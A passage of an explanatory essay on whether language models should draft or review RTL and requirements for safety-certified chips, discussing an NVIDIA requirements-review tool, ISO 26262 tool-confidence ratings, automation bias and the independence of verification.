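Railway engineers may get written advice sooner, because a 2026 draft amendment to their software standard covers support tools that use AI. The draft, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026), calls for validating the tools' output, keeping roles independent and recording which version of a model the team used. These points would apply equally well to RTL.

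### A reviewer at NVIDIA

There seems to be no published account of a safety-certified chip whose RTL came from a language model. The closest case studies concern software and documents. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a tool at NVIDIA that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. The tool uses language models to check whether each requirement is correct, complete, consistent with others and properly broken down.

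Five of the tool's eight stages are ordinary deterministic software, two are mixed, and one consists mainly of calls to language models. The tool can't edit the requirements. Di Miscio and Saracino rate its impact as TI2 because it could fail to report an error. They rate its error detection as TD1 because there are safeguards in the tool, in the workflow and in later steps. They therefore expect a tool confidence level of TCL1. They also specify that the tool must never be the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

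They chose a reviewer because a generator can put errors directly into the product, while a reviewer that doesn't edit anything can at worst make people overconfident. They plan to introduce generators later, with AI reviewers checking the output and people supervising both. For the same reason, they prefer false alarms to missed defects.

That preference has a limit, because engineers may stop reading warnings that are mostly false. The TD1 rating also depends on engineers reviewing every requirement as carefully as before, so that a defect the tool misses does no extra harm. The rating no longer holds if they start to skip requirements that the tool has approved. Di Miscio and Saracino list this kind of automation bias among the risks.

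*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a chain of AI tools for automotive software that design the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. Each tool is classified under ISO 26262, and established methods such as static analysis and code coverage check the results. Slotosch co-founded Validas, which sells tool qualification, and he presents the chain as a vision, not a finished product. For hardware, static analysis and code coverage would not be enough to justify TD1, the highest level of confidence that a tool's errors will be prevented or detected, because neither method compares a design with its requirements.

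### Could generated designs make chips safer?

The argument for using language models is that they can do checking that goes undone today. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that comparing all the related documents in a large project would involve tens of millions of pairs and take tens of thousands of working days by hand. No company does all of this, so some contradictions remain until late in the project or after it. A language model can read every pair, and the OpenTitan study showed that a model can find real contradictions even in a mature design.

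Formal proof is also expensive, and Intel used it only for selected parts of the Pentium 4. If models can draft the assertions and helper rules, companies could afford proofs for many more blocks. I think a generated queue with a complete proof is safer than a handwritten one with a week of simulation, as long as the contract is right.

Opponents doubt that companies will use the savings this way. A manager who gets RTL in a day instead of a month may shorten the schedule, or ask for a more complicated chip, and leave the verification budget as it was. Engineers would have to check more code they didn't write. Models can also produce convincing safety documents, so an assessor may receive a complete set of records that nobody at the company has thought through. And if one model drafts the requirements, design, tests and reviews, the process may lack the independence that the standards depend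 on, even if the records show it.

Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, analysed possible uses of language models throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. They expect substantial benefits, but also a significant source of development risk where safeguards are missing. They warn about engineers who trust the tools too much and about those who reject them without good reason. Rejecting a tool can also do harm if it means skipping an easy check that would have found a fault.

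The case for using language models in safety-relevant chips is strongest when the models add checks to a design that engineers would have verified thoroughly anyway. It is weaker when the models write the design, because the benefit then depends on independent checks that take time and money. Companies could gather better evidence by recording, for each fault they find late, who or what wrote the faulty code and which checks it had passed. Field data will come slowly, since chips for cars and aircraft take years to enter service, and a rare systematic fault may take years more to appear.
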